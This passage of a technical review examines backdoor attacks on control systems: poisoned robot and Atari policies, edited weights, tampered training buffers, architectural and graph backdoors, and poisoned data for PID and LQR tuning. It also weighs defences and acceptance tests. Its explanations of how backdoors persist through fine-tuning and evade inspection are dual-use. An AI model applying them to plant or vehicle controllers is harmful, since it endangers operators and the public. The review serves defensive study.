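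Two further studies ran physical trials of policies that had learned from demonstrations. They show whether a backdoor works on real equipment, but not whether it survives sim-to-real transfer. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the policy of a small robot arm learned each of four tasks from 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, to sort screws by colour and put workshop items in boxes.

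| Study | Policy learned from | Task success without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathbun and colleagues (Daze) | Simulator | Tasks completed in the recorded runs | Crashes in the recorded runs |
| Huang and colleagues, PPO policy | Simulator | 89.1% | Attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5% of trials |
| Huang and colleagues, second algorithm | Simulator | 90.7% | Attacker's manoeuvre in 76.3% of trials |
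| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Demonstrations | 48 of 80 | Attacker's movement in 46 of 80, task failure in 72 of 80 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Demonstrations | 37 of 40 | Attacker's result in 36 of 40 |

Huang and colleagues also ran three older attacks on the same robot, which succeeded in only 11.9% to 57.0% of trials. Two of them, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, had reached 88% to 100% in the simulated video games that Rathbun and colleagues used as benchmarks. The tasks differ, and Huang and colleagues had an incentive to make competing attacks look weak, so the move to hardware may explain only part of the drop. Still, the drop suggests that a high ASR in simulation is a poor predictor of ASR on a physical robot.

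Their explanation would apply to a plant as well. An attacker can put something in front of the robot's camera but cannot control the laser scanner's readings, which change from run to run. If the policy learned the trigger together with particular scanner readings, the trigger may fail when the readings differ. Similarly, someone who could influence one gauge on the distillation column would not control the other readings. Huang and colleagues overcame this problem by training with many versions of the trigger.

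*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* confirms that disrupting a robot is easier than steering it. With the trigger, the arm failed its task in 90% of trials but completed the attacker's chosen movement in only 57.5%. The 90% overstates the backdoor's effect, because the arm also failed 40% of the time without the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the sorting policy on three increasing amounts of clean data. The trigger still produced the attacker's result in four, four and three of five runs, and the arm sorted correctly in none of the fifteen. Five runs per amount are too few to show whether the drop from four to three is a real improvement. The robot and task stayed the same, so this was a milder adaptation than INFUSE's, whose backdoor also still affected a real arm afterwards. But this test is the closest of the physical tests to a factory setting, with ordinary industrial arms,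 a factory-like job and a buyer who fine-tunes on clean data.

The harmful action in the tests was to drop the workpiece partway through the lift. The arm stayed within its joint position, torque and force limits during the drop, so a safety monitor that checks only those limits would not detect it.

### Randomization while the policy learns the backdoor

Suppliers have good reasons to randomize. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained without randomization did about as well in simulation as the main policy, surviving 95% of the time against 91% on the same level. On the physical bicycle, they caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a drone trained to balance a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. The resulting policy scored 643 on 1,000 randomized episodes, against 440 for a policy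 trained with fixed values. This is weaker evidence about real equipment than the bicycle result, because the comparison took place in simulation, under the same kind of variation that the first policy had trained on.

A supplier who unknowingly uses a tampered simulator would therefore probably apply domain randomization inside it, and the policy would learn the triggered response under the same variations as the task. The Daze results fit this expectation for the trigger, which the simulator varied during training and which later worked on a real robot. Rathbun and colleagues say this variation made the attacker's action harder to learn, so the simulator had to disturb more of the training.

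Daze does not compare the same attack with and without randomized physics. Randomized physics could make the attacker's action even harder to learn, or it could make the backdoor work on more plants. If the second effect dominates, a supplier who randomizes widely to sell one controller to many sites would also make the backdoor work at more of them.

### Randomization by the operator after delivery

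The operator, by contrast, starts with a backdoor already in the weights and continues training in a clean simulator with randomization that the supplier did not use. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a backdoor survives this. It would not be difficult to test this by continuing to train a backdoored policy in a clean simulator, with and without randomization, and comparing the ASR before and after.

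Until someone does that, we can only infer the likely result from what the operator varies. Randomizing mass or friction would not teach a robot to ignore an unfamiliar object in its camera's view, but adding random objects to the scene might. On a distillation column, a trigger could be an unusual combination of readings. Randomizing the feed and the sensor errors would produce some unusual combinations, so randomization might work better there than on a robot with a camera.

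How often randomization would produce a trigger depends heavily on how many readings the trigger involves. Suppose each reading has to lie in one particular tenth of its randomized range, and the readings vary evenly and independently. A trigger with three readings would then appear about 1,000 times in a million steps, and training would have a fair number of chances to correct the response. A trigger with six would appear about once in a million steps. Readings on a real column move together, which makes some combinations much rarer than this, and a trigger outside the randomized range would never appear at all.

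The operator would not see the effect of such rare events in the training results either. If the trigger occurred in one episode out of 10,000 and reduced that episode's return to zero, the average return would fall by 0.01%, while the standard deviation for clean Waiter policies was about 4% of their return.

A study of four-legged robots offers an analogy, though it did not involve backdoors. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a walking policy in simulation with random pushes of up to 100 newtons. They then trained an adversarial policy to choose pushes of up to the same strength that would make the robot fall. The robot still fell, although it withstood stronger pushes than a policy trained without randomization. The team's explanation is that random disturbances hardly ever form the sequences, over many time steps, that bring the robot down.

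The team had earlier tested a simpler policy, trained without these random pushes, by applying four standard kinds of push. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also spent five minutes each trying to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. An operator who relies on random tests or skilled staff at commissioning could miss a weakness that a systematic search finds at once.

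The team also tested a different, more robust policy on a real robot. This policy had been part of a winning entry in a competition for underground robots. Errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's sense of its own tilt, combined with misleading speed commands, made it lose its balance both in simulation and in the laboratory. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed upright in both.

Nobody planted these weaknesses, so the study does not show that a backdoor would survive randomization. A planted response might be more stable, because the policy was trained to give it, or less stable, because it may depend on a narrower set of conditions. The reason for the failure does apply to backdoors. Averaging over random conditions protects a policy only against conditions that occur often enough to affect the average.

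As a remedy, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the robust policy with the adversary active in 5% of the training. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and its tracking of speed commands hardly changed. An operator with a good simulator could try the same on a purchased controller, even without knowing the trigger. The operator would train an adversary to find readings that make the controller misbehave, then fine-tune on them. It is untested whether an adversary would find a planted trigger, which may be a single narrow combination of readings, with normal behavior on nearby ones.

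An operator who randomizes more widely to remove a possible backdoor may end up with a controller that no longer works on the plant. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained controllers to swing a pendulum upright by moving the cart it hangs from. Only one of the swing-up controllers they tested in the laboratory worked, and its training had varied just three motor parameters by up to 5%. Controllers whose training had varied four parameters, or all of them, by up to 10% failed, as did those trained without randomization. Some of the controllers that failed had swung the pendulum up in all 100 simulated runs under moderate disturbance. Xu and Tran treat this as evidence from a limited set of experiments, and the number of parameters and the size of the variation changed together.

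### What an operator could see in the logs

Rathbun and colleagues argue that a developer would have trouble noticing the Daze attack because the tampering resembles ordinary domain randomization. Developers routinely add noise to a robot's images and actions during training so that the policy will tolerate faults. For example, the team's real depth camera returned zeros for part of the image when it faced bright objects, and a developer might imitate that fault in a simulator. Images altered by the attack look different from clean ones, but they could be mistaken for another simulated fault.

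Domain randomization could plausibly hide the attack. Training for Intersection lasted 2 million steps. The trigger appeared in about 1% of them and the simulator disturbed the robot in a further 2.3%, for a total of roughly 66,000 unusual steps. In a simulator with no randomization, anyone who looked through a few hundred random images would probably find several of these steps. They would be much harder to pick out if most images already contained artificial noise and hundreds of simulated robots were training at once. But the team neither asked anyone to look for the attack nor ran a detector on the training data, so its claim rests only on the attack's resemblance to domain randomization.

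A plant operator usually has less to inspect than the developer. A supplier may provide a performance report and perhaps a graph of the return during training. Since Daze does not alter the rewards, a check for tampered rewards would find nothing, and the return would be close to that of a clean policy.

A full record of readings, requested actions and resulting states would be more useful. Ordinary randomization disturbs the robot regardless of what the policy has just done, whereas the tampered simulator disturbs it mainly after the policy has ignored the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that new detection methods could look for this correlation, but they expect false alarms to be a problem. Records from early in training would be the best to check, because the disturbances generally become rarer as the policy learns to obey the trigger, and an operator who asks only for the finished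 policy's logs would miss most of them.

An operator could also replay some of the logged actions in a second, independent simulator and check whether the same states follow. If randomization was on, the supplier would have to deliver the random values its simulator drew for each episode, and any noise it added to the actions, so that the operator could reproduce them in the replay. As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect, though they add that inspection is not infallible.

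Logs from the running plant might also contain traces of a backdoor. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *BehaviorGuard* that backdoored policies have a slightly different action distribution from clean ones even when no trigger is present, mostly in the rare, extreme actions. Their defence uses this shift to detect and suppress the attacker's actions while the policy runs, and they report that it outperforms earlier defences on a range of benchmarks. If the finding holds for industrial controllers, a record of valve positions could reveal a backdoor that the average return does not. Extreme valve positions are rare in a well-run column, however, so a plant might need months of records to tell the effects of a backdoor from those of a new feedstock.

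## Tampering after training or in the surrounding software

The backdoors in BAFFLE, INFUSE and Daze are all in the policy's weights, so a plant that discarded those weights and retrained on clean data in a clean simulator would remove the backdoor too. But a controller also depends on its network definition (the list of operations that turn readings into actions) and on the software used to train it, and an attacker can tamper with either. An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished policy without any training, for example while repackaging a supplier's file for resale.

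Fine-tuning adjusts the weights and leaves everything else in the controller as it was. Suppose the network definition of the earlier two-input policy contains an extra fixed term:

u = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + 5·x₂

As before, x₂ stays at 0 in normal operation and x₂ = 1 is the trigger. This time the 5 is part of the definition, so training doesn't change it. Even if the plant resets w₁ and w₂ to random values and retrains for as long as it likes, the trigger will still add about 5 to the adjustment. Weight decay weakened the backdoor when the 5 was a weight, but here it only shrinks w₂ towards 0 and leaves the fixed term unchanged.

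Varied training data can still cancel the backdoor's effect. If x₂ fluctuates during training, the errors push w₂ towards −5 and the two terms cancel, although the backdoor remains in the definition. This works only if the training data contain something close to the trigger and a trainable weight acts on the same reading.

Tampered training software defeats fine-tuning by altering some of the plant's records before it calculates the weight updates, so the policy learns from poisoned data even if the original records are clean. Of the three cases, edited weights are the only one in which ordinary fine-tuning at least acts on the place where the backdoor is.

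### TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL on six Atari games

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on training software and an attack on finished weights. Both targeted policies that play Atari games from screen images.

The first attack, TrojanentRL, replaces the rollout buffer, which holds the policy's recent experience until the next weight update. The replacement buffer alters a small share of the records, including their rewards, so that the policy learns to respond to the trigger with the attacker's action. The attack can happen even when the developer running the training is honest. Vyas and colleagues trained each policy for 80 million steps and altered 16,000 to 20,000 of them (0.02% to 0.025%).

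InfrectroRL adds a backdoor to a finished policy without further training. The attacker edits a few neurons so that they stay inactive on normal images and force the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. The edit takes minutes of computing and no training data. The method was applied to policies trained for 10 million steps.

The table below gives three measures. The clean score is the policy's score without the trigger, as a share of an unmodified policy's score. The loss is the average drop in score when the trigger appears. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of actions in triggered games that match the attacker's chosen action.

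| Game | TrojanentRL, clean score | TrojanentRL, loss with trigger | TrojanentRL, ASR | InfrectroRL, clean score | InfrectroRL, loss with trigger | InfrectroRL, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Qbert | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% | 100.0% | 73.4% | 100.0% |
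| Seaquest | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100.0% | 94.4% | 75.6% | 100.0% |

InfrectroRL controlled the policy almost perfectly in every game, while TrojanentRL did so in only three. As in the robot-arm experiments, TrojanentRL often made the policy perform worse without making it take the attacker's action. In Breakout, its ASR was 29.9%, not much above the 25% expected from choosing randomly among the four actions, but the trigger still lowered the policy's score by 40.8%. In Space Invaders, the trigger lowered the score by 77.9%, although the policy took the attacker's action less than a quarter of the time.

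Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as comparable or superior to TrojDRL, an older attack that needs access to the whole training code. "Comparable" is fair, though TrojanentRL's attack success rate was slightly lower than TrojDRL's in four of the six games. A comparable result with less access is the more important finding for a buyer.

A buyer may be able to compare a policy backdoored with InfrectroRL with a clean one, because the attacker starts from someone else's clean policy, which may still be available. A plant that trains its own policy with a faulty buffer has no clean version unless it trains another with different software.

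### Retraining with the same software

According to the abstract, TrojanentRL's backdoor survives full retraining. Vyas and colleagues infer this from the assumption that the buyer will retrain with the same code, including the faulty buffer. They conclude that the attack is robust to every defence that relies on retraining or fine-tuning, but they did not run those defences against it or have a buyer retrain a delivered policy.

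The inference is reasonable for retraining from scratch, because every policy in the TrojanentRL columns was trained from scratch with the faulty buffer and acquired a backdoor. A buyer who retrained the same way would in effect repeat the experiment. The assumption is also plausible, as developers seldom edit such components because small changes to training code can noticeably worsen the result. Tampered components have also reached users. In late 2022, the developers of the machine-learning library PyTorch found that someone had compromised a package that its test releases depended on.

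The inference is weaker for fine-tuning. A plant that fine-tuned a clean policy for 100,000 steps with the faulty buffer would feed it only 20 to 25 altered steps at the rates in the paper. Ma and colleagues found in UNIDOOR that finished policies are harder to backdoor than untrained ones, so that few steps might not implant a backdoor. They might be enough to maintain one that the policy already had. No published work has measured either case.

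This assumption also limits the attack. TrojanentRL survives retraining because the faulty buffer remains in use, so a buyer who trains a new policy with a clean buffer gets a clean policy.

In principle, this type of attack could affect Yokogawa's service for customers who create their own controllers, because one faulty component in the supplier's software could reach every policy those customers train.

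### InfrectroRL against two defences

The team tested InfrectroRL against two published defences for reinforcement-learning policies, SHINE and BIRD, in the three games that other researchers had originally used to test them. Both defences look for the trigger in the policy's inputs and then retrain the policy to ignore it. The figures below are average game scores after the defence. In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21.

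| Game | TrojDRL policy after SHINE | InfrectroRL policy after SHINE | TrojDRL policy after BIRD | InfrectroRL policy after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330.0 | 5.0 | 275.0 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545.0 | 190.0 | 548.0 | 263.5 |

Both defences repaired the TrojDRL policies but failed on InfrectroRL in Pong and Breakout. They failed less completely in Space Invaders, where a normal policy scores about 600 and a 73.4% loss would leave a triggered policy with about 160. By that rough calculation, BIRD recovered nearly a quarter of the loss, and the best InfrectroRL game after BIRD reached 620. The paper gives only one set of scores per defended policy, presumably with the trigger present, so the scores don't show whether a defence also damaged the policy's normal play.

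These tests involved some retraining, so they are evidence that InfrectroRL can withstand more than simple inspection. They do not show whether the backdoor survives when a buyer fine-tunes the edited policy on clean data for a new task. An experiment on image classifiers suggests that edited weights can be fragile. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues took a network that recognised German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. A backdoor added by editing weights directly, following *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), disappeared after a single epoch, while one from poisoned training data faded more slowly. InfrectroRL's edits might last longer, but until somebody tests them with this kind of fine-tuning, their persistence at a plant is unknown.

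Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an edit of this type changes normal performance, which they use to argue that it is hard to detect. On normal inputs, the edited policy performs as well as the original policy would with the affected neurons removed. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that

|J(π) − J(π_p)| ≤ 2·r_max·[γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

where J is the expected return, π is the original policy, π_p is the version without those neurons and r_max is the largest reward per step. B measures the size of the removed weights, σ is the spread of the random variation in the policy's actions, and δ measures how differently the environment moves from state to state under the two policies. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a common setting, the right-hand side is 19,800δ + 200B/σ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two returns can never differ by more than 100 anyway.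 The limit therefore tells a buyer something only when δ is below about 0.005 and B is less than half of σ. The measured clean scores, from 85.2% to 100%, are better evidence of what an acceptance test would see.

The edit might be more noticeable in a small controller. The column policy described earlier has 64 units in each hidden layer, so losing one removes a larger share of the network than it would in a large image model.

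### Network definitions and computational graphs

In a peer-reviewed paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues designed an architectural backdoor that works like the fixed 5 in the two-input policy. They added operations with no trainable weights to an image classifier's definition. These operations detect the trigger in the original image and pass a late layer a signal large enough to overwhelm the normal calculation.

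On a standard set of images in ten classes, the network was 80.2% accurate without the trigger and 10.0% accurate with it, the same as guessing. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive the buyer's training. It survived fine-tuning on the Belgian traffic signs. They also discarded all the weights and retrained the network from scratch on photographs of celebrities' faces, 50 times for each type of attack. This removed the backdoors from poisoned data and edited weights, but the one in the network's definition still reduced accuracy to chance. In the published examples, the triggered network labelled every face as Will Smith. These tests measured persistence through full retraining, which Vyas and colleagues only inferred for TrojanentRL.

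Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe the limits of this early design. The attacker could make the network fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. If the extra operations fired by accident during training, the trainable weights could learn to cancel them, as w₂ does when it moves to −5. Almost all the backdoored definitions from an automated search lost their effect this way within a few epochs.

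Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) removed most of these limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*. Their backdoors respond to a trigger of the attacker's choice, produce a chosen output and work on networks that already have trained weights. The added logic has no learned weights, so it gives the same result however the buyer trains the rest of the network. Langford and colleagues also asked machine-learning developers to review network definitions. The developers identified the suspicious parts as a backdoor in only 37% of cases, and they preferred the backdoored model to the clean one in 33% of paired comparisons. Coding style influenced their choices more than the backdoor did. Language models were better than the developers at finding the backdoors.

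To prepare a finished model for use, developers usually export its definition and weights together as a computational graph, a file that lists every operation and the connections between them. These files can contain extra operations that change the model's output, although they have a reputation for safety because, unlike some older model formats, they don't run arbitrary programs when opened.

*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) is a company post from HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for model files. Ring and Divyanshu altered the definition of a small network that detects people in images. The trigger suppressed detection every time, both before and after fine-tuning on clean data, and the backdoor still worked after they converted the model to two common deployment formats. For comparison, they planted a conventional backdoor in the weights. Its trigger worked on 73.8%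 of images before clean fine-tuning and 35.7% afterwards. They describe this as more than halving the backdoor's effect, but the unmodified model missed 36.2% of the same triggered images, so fine-tuning had removed the backdoor completely.

HiddenLayer's comparison makes altered graphs look more exceptional than they are. Its conventional backdoor was weak and lowered clean accuracy by nine percentage points, whereas INFUSE showed that a well-placed backdoor in the weights can withstand fine-tuning. The claim that graph alterations persist is much better supported, because the peer-reviewed work found the same thing under harder conditions. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that no mainstream benchmark contains models with labelled malicious structures, so an outsider cannot easily check the detection rate of HiddenLayer's scanner, or any other, or whether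 a repair was complete.

### A second network inside a robot controller

These experiments used image classifiers. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) applies a similar idea to a control policy. The simulated robot has two independently driven wheels, patrols a shop, and returns to a charging station when needed. A neural network takes the robot's position, direction and destination and outputs the two wheel speeds. The network learned to copy a conventional controller from about 100,000 recorded steps. It followed the test path nearly as well, with an accumulated position error of 57.84, compared with 54.82 for the conventional controller.

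The attacker adds a second network that runs beside the first and outputs one number, m, which multiplies both wheel speeds:

u′ = m·u

In normal operation, m is close to 1 and the second network has no visible effect. In a small area around the charging station, m falls to 0 in one version and the robot stops. In the other version, m rises to 10 there and the robot suddenly accelerates. The original controller's weights do not change.

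Younesi and colleagues measured the average distance of m from 1 as a fraction of the range of m in the second network's training data. For the stopping version, this fraction was 0.901 inside the area and 0.011 outside it, and the robot halted about 9 cm from the charging point. For the accelerating version, it was 0.925 inside and 0.034 outside.

The 0.034 is a fraction of m's range, which is 9 in that version (from 1 to 10). Outside the area, m was off by about 0.3 on average, equivalent to a 30% error in wheel speed. The published plot shows m near 1 for most of the trip, so most of the error probably comes from a few moments near the edge of the area. Even so, the accelerating version was less well hidden than its score suggests.

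Both tests ran in simulation, each apparently on a single route. The simulation models only the geometry of the robot's movement, not its mass. On a real robot, a separate limit on motor speed could block the tenfold acceleration but not the stop, because a stopped robot is within the limit.

This backdoor is also easier to find than Younesi and colleagues suggest. They describe the trigger as a rare condition, but the robot enters the trigger area every time it recharges. An acceptance test that included one trip to the charger would expose the fault, though staff might mistake it for a sensor problem.

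The team did not test fine-tuning, and its effect would depend on when the attacker acts. In the paper's scenario, someone inserts the second network at deployment or through a later software update. If the plant has already fine-tuned the controller by then, that training cannot affect the second network. If the plant fine-tunes the combined controller, training could correct the response directly, provided the training software treats the second network's weights as adjustable and the data include trips to the charger.

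The second network has about 4,600 weights and the controller about 100,000, so the addition makes the controller roughly 5% larger. This barely changes the file size, but a diagram would clearly show a second branch in a controller that should have a single chain of four layers. An engineer who knows the intended design can recognise that the branch should not be there without knowing what it does. Younesi and colleagues argue that a learned network is harder to recognise as malicious than an explicit rule in the program, and its purpose probably is harder to identify.

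### Removing each kind of tampering

Edited weights are the easiest kind of tampering to deal with if the original supplier publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing any weight changes the code, so a plant can detect an altered file in a few minutes and download the original. The check works only if the checksum comes through a channel that the person who repackaged the file does not control, and it cannot detect tampering by the supplier. It also fails when an integrator has legitimately fine-tuned the policy, because the file is then supposed to differ. In that case the plant could also ask for the supplier's original file and repeat the fine-tuning itself, but it would need the integrator's data and settings.

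If no trustworthy original exists, the plant has to retrain from scratch. Fine-tuning takes less training and might be enough, since the hand-edited traffic-sign network lost its backdoor quickly, but InfrectroRL's results against SHINE and BIRD are a reason not to rely on it.

To guard against an altered definition or graph, the plant can write a new definition from the supplier's description of the network and load the delivered weights into it. The new version leaves out any extra operations or hidden second network. Writing it is a small programming job for a controller with two hidden layers. The engineer then checks that both versions give matching outputs on a year of recorded readings. The plant puts the rebuilt version into service and discards the delivered one, so it does not need to find the trigger.

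Getting the description may be harder, because a supplier might regard the design as a trade secret, so a plant would do best to ask for it in the purchase contract. The rebuilt version might also perform slightly worse and need some fine-tuning if the original network's weights had adapted to small signals from the extra operations during training. Large image networks take far more work to rebuild, and reading their definitions is unreliable, given the developers' 37% detection rate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose a simpler rule of rejecting any definition with a direct connection from the input to the output. But many legitimate designs use connections that skip layers, so the rule might also exclude good controllers.

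Rebuilding the definition does not remove a backdoor in the weights, including one introduced by a faulty training component. A plant that suspects TrojanentRL or a similar attack therefore needs a clean copy of the training software and a new policy trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the old policy with clean software may not remove the backdoor, because the results of clean fine-tuning are uncertain.

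None of these studies estimates what retraining would cost a plant, but computing time is unlikely to be the main expense. If a simulated column ran at 1,000 steps a second, the 80 million steps that Vyas and colleagues used for each game would take about 22 hours. The plant would also need a simulator that nobody has tampered with, and training software from an independent source. Widely used algorithms such as PPO have several independent versions, but a supplier's proprietary algorithm may have none, in which case the plant would have to switch to another algorithm and tune it.

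Commissioning would probably be the most expensive step, because a retrained policy is a new policy and should have the same months of supervised use as the first one. A plant that cannot tell which part somebody tampered with would need to rebuild the definition, retrain with independent software and commission the result, which is most of the work it paid the supplier to do.

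## BADControl: a backdoor in PID and LQR controllers

In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted a backdoor in controllers that have no neural network, the kind most plants still rely on. They did it by altering the data that software uses to calculate the controllers' adjustable numbers. These controllers have only a handful of such numbers, which seems to leave little room for a backdoor, while the column policy described earlier has about 5,600 weights.

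### How PID and LQR controllers work

A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) keeps one measurement at its target by adjusting one output. For the level in the distillation column, the error e is the target minus the gauge reading, and the controller sets the valve to

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term moves the valve in proportion to the present error. The second adds up past errors, which removes a small offset that would otherwise persist. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and eases the valve back before the level overshoots. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd.

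Hägglund and Guzmán, in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, estimate that PID accounts for more than 90% of industrial control. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) reports that, in a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers, 97% of the regulatory loops, which hold flows, levels and temperatures at their targets, used PID. Although the survey is old, later authors still cite it, and nothing suggests that the share has fallen sharply.

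PID has lasted partly because plant staff can maintain it themselves. It works reasonably well in most applications, usually without a process model, as the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) notes. Staff can switch a loop to manual during maintenance and change its gains while it runs. Hägglund and Guzmán write that other controllers often lack these functions or need outside consultants to enable them. More advanced control usually runs on top of PID loops. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes that this is true of most industrial model predictive control, which plans ahead with a process model.

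An LQR controller (linear-quadratic regulator) uses several measurements at once. It multiplies each one's deviation from its target by a fixed gain and adds up the results. The gains minimise a total cost over time,

Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

where x holds the deviations, u holds the control actions, and the engineer chooses Q and R to set how much deviations matter compared with control effort. LQR is more common in vehicles and aircraft than in process plants.

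### A stable loop with a large peak

A controller and its process together form a closed loop, and a closed loop can behave well in steady operation yet greatly amplify a signal at one frequency. Take a tank whose valve responds slowly. A simple model of how its level responds to the valve is

P(s) = 1/(s(s + 1))

To find the response to a sine wave of frequency ω, replace s with jω, where j² = −1. The size of the result is the gain, the factor by which the process enlarges or shrinks the wave. If a controller moves the valve by K times the error, the response from target to level becomes

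T(s) = K/(s² + s + K)

This loop is stable for every positive K, because all the coefficients in the denominator are positive. At ω = 0 the gain is K/K = 1, so the level settles exactly on its target whatever K is. At ω = √K, however, s² equals −K and cancels the last term, which leaves

|T| = K/√K = √K

The gain at that frequency is 1 when K = 1 and 10 when K = 100. With K = 100, a 1 cm ripple in the gauge reading becomes a 10 cm swing in the real level, but a ripple ten times slower grows by only about 1%. Someone who changes the target slowly would therefore see almost no difference between the two loops.

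A sudden change of target does reveal the difference. The level overshoots by about 16% of the change when K = 1. When K = 100, it overshoots by about 85% and takes about ten cycles to settle. Engineers still tune most PID loops by making such a step change and looking at the response, according to *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection*.

The H∞ norm, or peak gain, is the largest gain over all frequencies. Control engineers often give it in decibels, 20·log₁₀ of the gain, so a gain of 10 is 20 dB.

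### Poisoned data in two driving tasks

BADControl raises this peak on purpose. In its scenario, a designer collects recordings of control actions and measurements, and software calculates the controller's gains directly from them. An attacker who can reach the recordings, for example at an outside data supplier, slightly alters some of them to raise the peak gain while keeping the loop stable. Later, the attacker activates the backdoor by making something in the controller's surroundings vary at the peak's frequency.

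The stability requirement makes this a backdoor, because plant staff would notice an unstable controller by commissioning at the latest. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* had already shown that small changes to the data behind an LQR controller can force it into a policy of the attacker's choice. *Analysis and Mitigation of Data injection Attacks against Data-Driven Control* (Anand, 2025) and *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that lead the designer to an unstable controller.

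Burbano and colleagues tested cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, on lane keeping and on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. For cruise control, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the car hits the vehicle in front. For lane keeping, they measured how much of the car's width crossed the lane marking. They exposed the clean and backdoored controllers to the same trigger.

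| Task and controller | Result measured | Clean controller | Backdoored controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID, gentler trigger | Runs ending in a crash | 0% | 33.3% |
| Cruise control, PID, stronger trigger | Runs ending in a crash | 0% | 100% |
| Cruise control, LQR, gentler trigger | Runs ending in a crash | 0% | 77.8% |
| Cruise control, LQR, stronger trigger | Runs ending in a crash | 0% | 100% |
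| Lane keeping, PID | Car's width over the line | 0% | 62.0% |
| Lane keeping, LQR | Car's width over the line | 0% | 43.0% |

The 100% crash rate in the abstract applies only to the stronger trigger. Clean lane keeping has a 0% rate because the team set the trigger's strength to the point where a clean car just touched the line. Distance from the lane centre is a fairer comparison. With the dimensions in the paper, a clean car drifts about 0.76 m, and the backdoored cars drift about 2.05 m with PID and 1.65 m with LQR, or 2.7 and 2.2 times as far.

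In one simulated crash, the backdoored car responded too late and too strongly. It was still braking when the car ahead sped up, and it was accelerating when that car braked again.

The team also ran two small robot vehicles in a laboratory, one following the other. The backdoored follower crashed in 50% of runs with the weakest trigger and in every run with either of two stronger ones, while the clean follower never crashed. Each trigger strength seems to have had about a dozen runs, so the 50% is a rough estimate.

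### The size of the peak and normal performance

The next table gives the peak gain of each poisoned controller in simulation. The last column shows the effect of regularization, which penalises large values during tuning and is one of the two defences the team proposes.

| Controller | Peak gain after poisoning | Peak gain with regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB (1.5 times) | 0.93 dB (1.1 times) |
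| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB (5.2 times) | 14.31 dB (5.2 times) |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB (2.5 times) | 3.67 dB (1.5 times) |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB (1.9 times) | 0 dB (1.0 times) |

An appendix gives 7.96 dB for the lane-keeping LQR controller, described there as the same as in the main experiments, so that controller may have amplified the signal 2.5 times rather than 1.9. The peak was 0 dB without poisoning. The attacker raised it to 7.96 dB by altering 10% of the data, changing each value by at most a thousandth of the largest recorded value. Someone looking through the recordings probably wouldn't notice such changes.

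The car under PID cruise control crashed in every run with the stronger trigger, although the controller's peak gain was only 1.5. A car following 15 or 20 metres behind another has little margin for error. On a column with a wide permitted range of levels, the same amplification might only waste some steam.

Burbano and colleagues give little evidence about normal performance. They report that the robot vehicles had no collisions without the trigger, but not how closely the backdoored controllers followed their targets compared with clean ones. A controller can avoid collisions and still overshoot badly. In the textbook loop, a peak of 5.2 corresponds to K = 27 and an overshoot of about 74%, which engineers would reject. The cruise controller is a different system with more measurements, so its peak might be harder to notice, but a step test would have shown whether it was.

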